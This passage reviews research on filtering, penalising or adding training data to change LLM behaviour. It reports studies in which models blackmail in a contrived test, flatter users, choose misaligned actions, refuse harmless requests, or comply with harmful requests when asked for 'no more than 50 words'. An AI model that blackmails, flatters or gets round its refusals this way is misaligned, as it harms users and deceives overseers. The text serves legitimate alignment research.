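Kowal and colleagues also built four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad data. The bad halves were misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, and a judge rated how "evil" or sycophantic the models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Deleting the highest-scoring examples generally lowered these ratings a lot, while training on only those examples raised them. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil rating of about 1, and training on only its highest-scoring examples gave a rating about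 ten times as high. Having less data can't explain changes in both directions, so the scores must contain information about the examples' effects.

Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter was competitive when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. It was also about 20 times faster than either influence method. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, 1,161 with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The last two figures exclude the time spent calculating the curvature.

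Kowal and colleagues then tested the vector filter on real data, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. About 2–3% of the collection is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also raised the score to 67, but raised the evil rating only to 0.8.

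A random 5% of the data would also have contained far fewer toxic conversations and might have changed the model less, so the selection method may not be the reason the model seems safer with no apparent drawback.

### Seven ordinary habits

Rosser and Lee's main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had finished mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo's own fine-tuning data that kept the original mix of categories. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains small added matrices called adapters.

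They chose seven habits that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

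The researchers wrote 100 test questions for each habit and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked all the training examples with each method, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model from the same starting point. The baseline was a model retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random.

Refusal was the only habit that filtering clearly reduced, and the judge and the probe reduced it most. For the other six habits, the methods generally did no better than random deletion. For example, deleting the 2,500 highest-scoring examples didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) used the word "valid" along with words like "feelings" or "concern".

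The apparent exception, filtering with the probe for ethical frameworks, probably came from a training run that went badly. The retrained model's scores on the other six habits were also like those of the model before fine-tuning, and without those tests the filter would have looked successful.

Rosser and Lee also tested one combination, the judge and the habit of presenting both sides, by deleting data in successive steps. The habit became less common as they deleted more, but it declined just as much when they deleted data at random. A developer without a random baseline could have credited the judge with the whole decline.

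Finally, Rosser and Lee removed the double asterisks that mark bold type from the data and retrained, but the share of answers containing bold type didn't fall. This is their most surprising and most disputed result. One reader who attempted a quick replication with the help of an AI model found that removing bold type did help when applied to the right examples. The same reader found bold type in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with Rosser and Lee's 29%, perhaps because the questions were different. If the higher figure is right, the model had much less of this habit left to learn from fine-tuning.

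### Why most of the habits survived

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach each habit through a great many examples that each contribute a little, so no small group is responsible. Or the starting model may already have the habits as parts of an assistant character, which fine-tuning on almost any assistant data may bring out.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides. The habits of using bold type and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. The researchers then took the examples that the judge or probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal and added them to the coding data, and refusal came back. Deleting these examples reduced refusal and adding them increased it,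 which is the strongest causal evidence in the study.

The coding result fits both explanations, since coding answers could contain faint traces of every habit. Other tests favour the explanation that the model already had a character before fine-tuning. At that stage, only 14.5% of its answers were usable as replies from an assistant, compared with 49% after the researchers' fine-tuning and 98% for the published OLMo model. Some of the apparent change in habits was therefore a change in whether the model answered the question. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with "Okay", or counted only usable answers, the model before fine-tuning looked more like the fine-tuned one on every habit. A fairly large gap remained only for bold type, validating feelings and refusal.

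They also cut off responses from the published model just before a habit appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The continuations suggested that fine-tuning had taught only two of the habits, refusal and validating feelings. But filtering didn't remove the habit of validating feelings, so a character that existed before fine-tuning can't fully explain why habits survived filtering.

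Mid-training had already included Tulu 3, a source of some of the later fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated part of the experiment with a version of OLMo from before mid-training, fine-tuning it for four times as long. Most of the same habits appeared. Filtering worked somewhat better than in the original experiment, especially at the 10% filtering level for validating feelings. We would expect this if text from earlier stages of training can stand in for the deleted examples.

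In its experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in a contrived test that gives a model a chance to blackmail someone. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's response or the original one in OLMo's data involved role-play. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect on blackmail, as with the prompts that mentioned dates. Keeping the prompts but switching to the original responses eliminated the blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for only those 540 prompts was enough to produce it.

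The researchers point out that deletion suits behaviours that depend on a few particular examples. If any large enough part of the data can produce a behaviour, deleting a small part has no effect. Replacing responses makes a larger change than deletion and keeps the mix of prompts the same. But role-play is not the only possible cause of the change in blackmail, because almost every replacement they tried affected it. Substituting Gemini's responses on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset increased it.

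Which model wrote the responses also mattered. When the researchers used responses from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, the trained model's rates of blackmail and of doubting the date moved towards those of the model that wrote them. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when told repeatedly that it was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on who wrote the responses. The three traits therefore probably don't transfer together as a single "Gemini character". Changing the model that writes the responses may do more than filtering them.

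Rosser and Lee's experiment has limits that could make filtering look worse than it is. Training small adapters on 1% of the data may teach the model less than full fine-tuning would, so more of its behaviour would come from the starting model. The 100 questions per habit may also be too few to detect modest effects. If each answer were scored only as showing the habit or not, chance in the answers alone could make two models differ by up to about 14 points. The study also covers only fine-tuning data, and filtering a pretraining corpus is a different problem.

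### Filtering preference data

Filtering preference-training data also affected refusal. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training with DPO, it still refused, but it complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

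The researchers found 150 requests that produced this change. For each one, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful response, then averaged the differences to get a direction. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the training data, they similarly subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. Pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction ranked highest. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with an offensive or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

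They then changed the data, repeated preference training and tested the model on 120 real prompts of the same form:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with a response from the four worst source models | 84% |

Deleting 30,000 pairs worked better when the probe chose them than when they were chosen by a judge that rated toxicity, by a version of LESS adapted to preference data, or at random. With the smallest deletions, however, the judge and LESS did better than the probe. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

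The last row of the table involves a much larger deletion than the first, which removed 8% of the pairs. Twenty models wrote the responses, and if they had all contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that choosing by source is more precise.

Side effects were small. Deleting examples did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, while swapping the responses slightly lowered mathematics scores. Both methods made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

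This fault may have been easier to filter out than most of OLMo 3's habits because each preference pair contrasts a response that complies with one that refuses. An ordinary fine-tuning example contains only one response, so it's less clear what the model will learn from it.

The probe needs a model that already shows the problem, but in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict problems before preference training begins. They run the preference pairs through the model as it is before that training and use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. They group related features and measure how much more often each group is active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They predict that training will strengthen the groups that are more active in the chosen responses.

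The test used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, OLMo's set of about 260,000 preference pairs. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). These figures are for training on the entire dataset, so they don't measure how well the method predicts the effect of deleting part of it.

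Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent unwanted changes, either by filtering the data or by changing the training process. The most successful alternative was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from the reward r that a response earns in training:

r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted trait, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Preference training on Dolci had made models comply with more harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the data from teaching a behaviour, whereas a larger λ can push the model further toward the opposite behaviour.

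Formatting was easier to change here than in Rosser and Lee's study. Filtering tokens associated with one style feature, such as bold type or tables, brought formatting close to its level before preference training. But it often reduced the other features too, since they tend to occur together.

Narrow behaviours were harder to reduce. The team picked four that the method had flagged: praising users for nonsensical physics theories, writing an objectionable kind of fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing web links on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Deleting the fan fiction from the preference data left some of the behaviour in place, and the team found a much larger cluster of similar text in the supervised fine-tuning data. The main comparisons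 are with the model before preference training and the model trained on all the data, so they don't show what deleting examples at random would have done.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the methods into Silico, its platform for model developers. Its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), presents the safety case as finding and removing bugs in the data. The paper gives filtering a smaller role because reward shaping was the more reliable fix. The announcement acknowledges that the methods only partly reduced invented links and didn't fully remove the physics flattery.

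### Penalising toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began with an ordinary influence-function filter for toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, scored every training example by its estimated influence on toxic completions, deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21%.

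They attribute this to two problems. Common words and punctuation can give an example a high score, even though they are unrelated to toxicity. And a long document with one toxic sentence gets only one score, so the harmless text hides the toxic sentence.

Their method therefore calculates influence on toxic completions minus influence on harmless ones, and it does so separately for each token. It looks for documents with many tokens in the top 1% of scores, then selects those tokens and their neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens. Instead of deleting the selected tokens, it penalises the model for predicting them:

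loss = −Σ log P(other tokens) + λ Σ log P(selected tokens)

With λ = 1, training pushes the probability of a selected token down as strongly as it would normally push it up. The table gives results for Pythia-1B. A prompt counts as toxic if at least one of 25 completions was toxic, and the last column measures how often the model correctly predicts the final word of a passage:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Last-word accuracy |
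|---|---|---|
| No change | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| Delete examples containing banned words | 44.8% | 49.8% |
| Delete examples that a toxicity classifier flags | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Reward model that steers the output | 13.8% | 52.2% |
| IF-GUIDE | 6.5% | 46.4% |

IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity most, but it also somewhat reduced general ability. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2. It rose much less, by at most 0.5%, when Coalson and colleagues applied the method to a model that had already finished pretraining.

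The comparison changes two things at once, because IF-GUIDE both picks different text and treats it differently. Penalising the tokens that a toxicity classifier picks might work just as well. A developer could test this and also penalise the same number of random tokens as a baseline.

Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one GPU with a billion-parameter Llama model. Using Pythia-160M instead, along with faster arithmetic, cut this to 7.5 hours, and the data selected with the small model worked about as well for training the larger models.

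### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Adding text produced the largest change in behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying the text about AI. In one condition, synthetic documents describing AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the data. Another condition used similar documents in which the AI behaves badly. A third used a blocklist, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, to remove existing discussion of AI and replaced it with other text.

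The researchers tested each model on scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They had written documents to match some of these scenarios and held others out:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
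| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI serve as a control because they resemble the others in subject and format. The difference between 51% and 9% must therefore come largely from how the AI behaves in the documents. The result for held-out scenarios also shows that the model didn't simply memorise answers, although all the scenarios share the same two-choice format.

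The benefit lasted through later training. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so an effect measured after pretraining can change sign by the end of training.

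Most of the benefit also appeared when the researchers added the positive documents only in the last 10% of pretraining. The average score across seven benchmarks of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

The researchers wrote roughly 7.5 million documents about well-behaved AI, which together produced a large improvement of 36 points. If each contributed equally, one document would account for about 0.000005 points. The result is a good reason for developers to add this kind of text, but it can't show which documents, let alone which sentences, caused the improvement. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so finding out by retraining on random subsets of the documents would be extremely expensive.

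### Filtering for general ability

Filters for general quality mostly delete text that is unhelpful rather than harmful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the advantage of unfiltered text depended on model size. With a pool of 670 million tokens, a model with 15 million parameters always did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered pool. Only models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on every filtered version.

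When the researchers added random strings of letters to the training data, they did little lasting harm to large models. Adding web pages with their words in random order eventually helped, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared near each other.

The computing power needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text is projected to overtake a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the estimated computing power used in the largest pretraining runs so far, so quality filters should remain useful for a while.

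The result also doesn't imply that developers should keep text that teaches bad behaviour. The researchers expect false statements to do harm that junk doesn't, since a model trained often enough on a wrong capital for France will learn it. A flattering reply is more like a false statement than like junk, because it shows the model a specific wrong way to respond to a realistic prompt.

Developers often want fine-tuning examples that improve a particular skill. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) argues that comparisons between methods for selecting these examples usually conflate two choices. The first is the representation, which turns each candidate and each example of the target skill into a list of numbers. The second is the algorithm that uses the distances between these lists to pick a fixed number of candidates. The paper separates the two because either could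 explain why one method beats another.

Heo and colleagues' pairwise term mostly changed how the examples were combined, which turned a selection worse than random into a better one. Rosser and Lee tried many kinds of score but always deleted the highest-ranked examples, so their results don't rule out that the same scores would work better with a rule that accounts for redundancy.

### How the methods compare

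| Method | What it estimates | Cost | Result against random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | How likely an example looks to encourage the behaviour | About $500 for 378,000 preference pairs | Better on planted financial advice and on refusal in OLMo 3, but not on the other six habits |
| Probe | How closely an example's activations match the behaviour | About $30 for the same pairs, once built | Better on planted financial advice, refusal in OLMo 3 and harmful compliance in OLMo 2 |
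| Influence functions with EK-FAC | The effect of slightly reweighting an example on the probability of chosen replies | About 2 hours on eight GPUs for 25,000 examples | No clear advantage on planted financial advice |
| Vector filter | How far an example's activations lie along a concept direction | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples | Main tests used other baselines |
| Concept Influence | The effect of slightly reweighting an example on a concept's activation | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus the curvature calculation | Main tests used other baselines |
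| Comparing features of chosen and rejected responses | Which features training on the whole dataset will strengthen | Training a sparse autoencoder and running the data through the model | Main tests used other baselines |
| IF-GUIDE | The effect of slightly reweighting a token on toxic text, relative to harmless text | 7.5 GPU-hours per billion tokens with a small model | Main tests used other baselines, including a toxicity filter, which it beat |
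| Adding documents about well-behaved AI | The combined effect of millions of documents, measured directly | About 20,000 GPU-hours per model | Not a removal method, but it beat filtering out discussion of AI |
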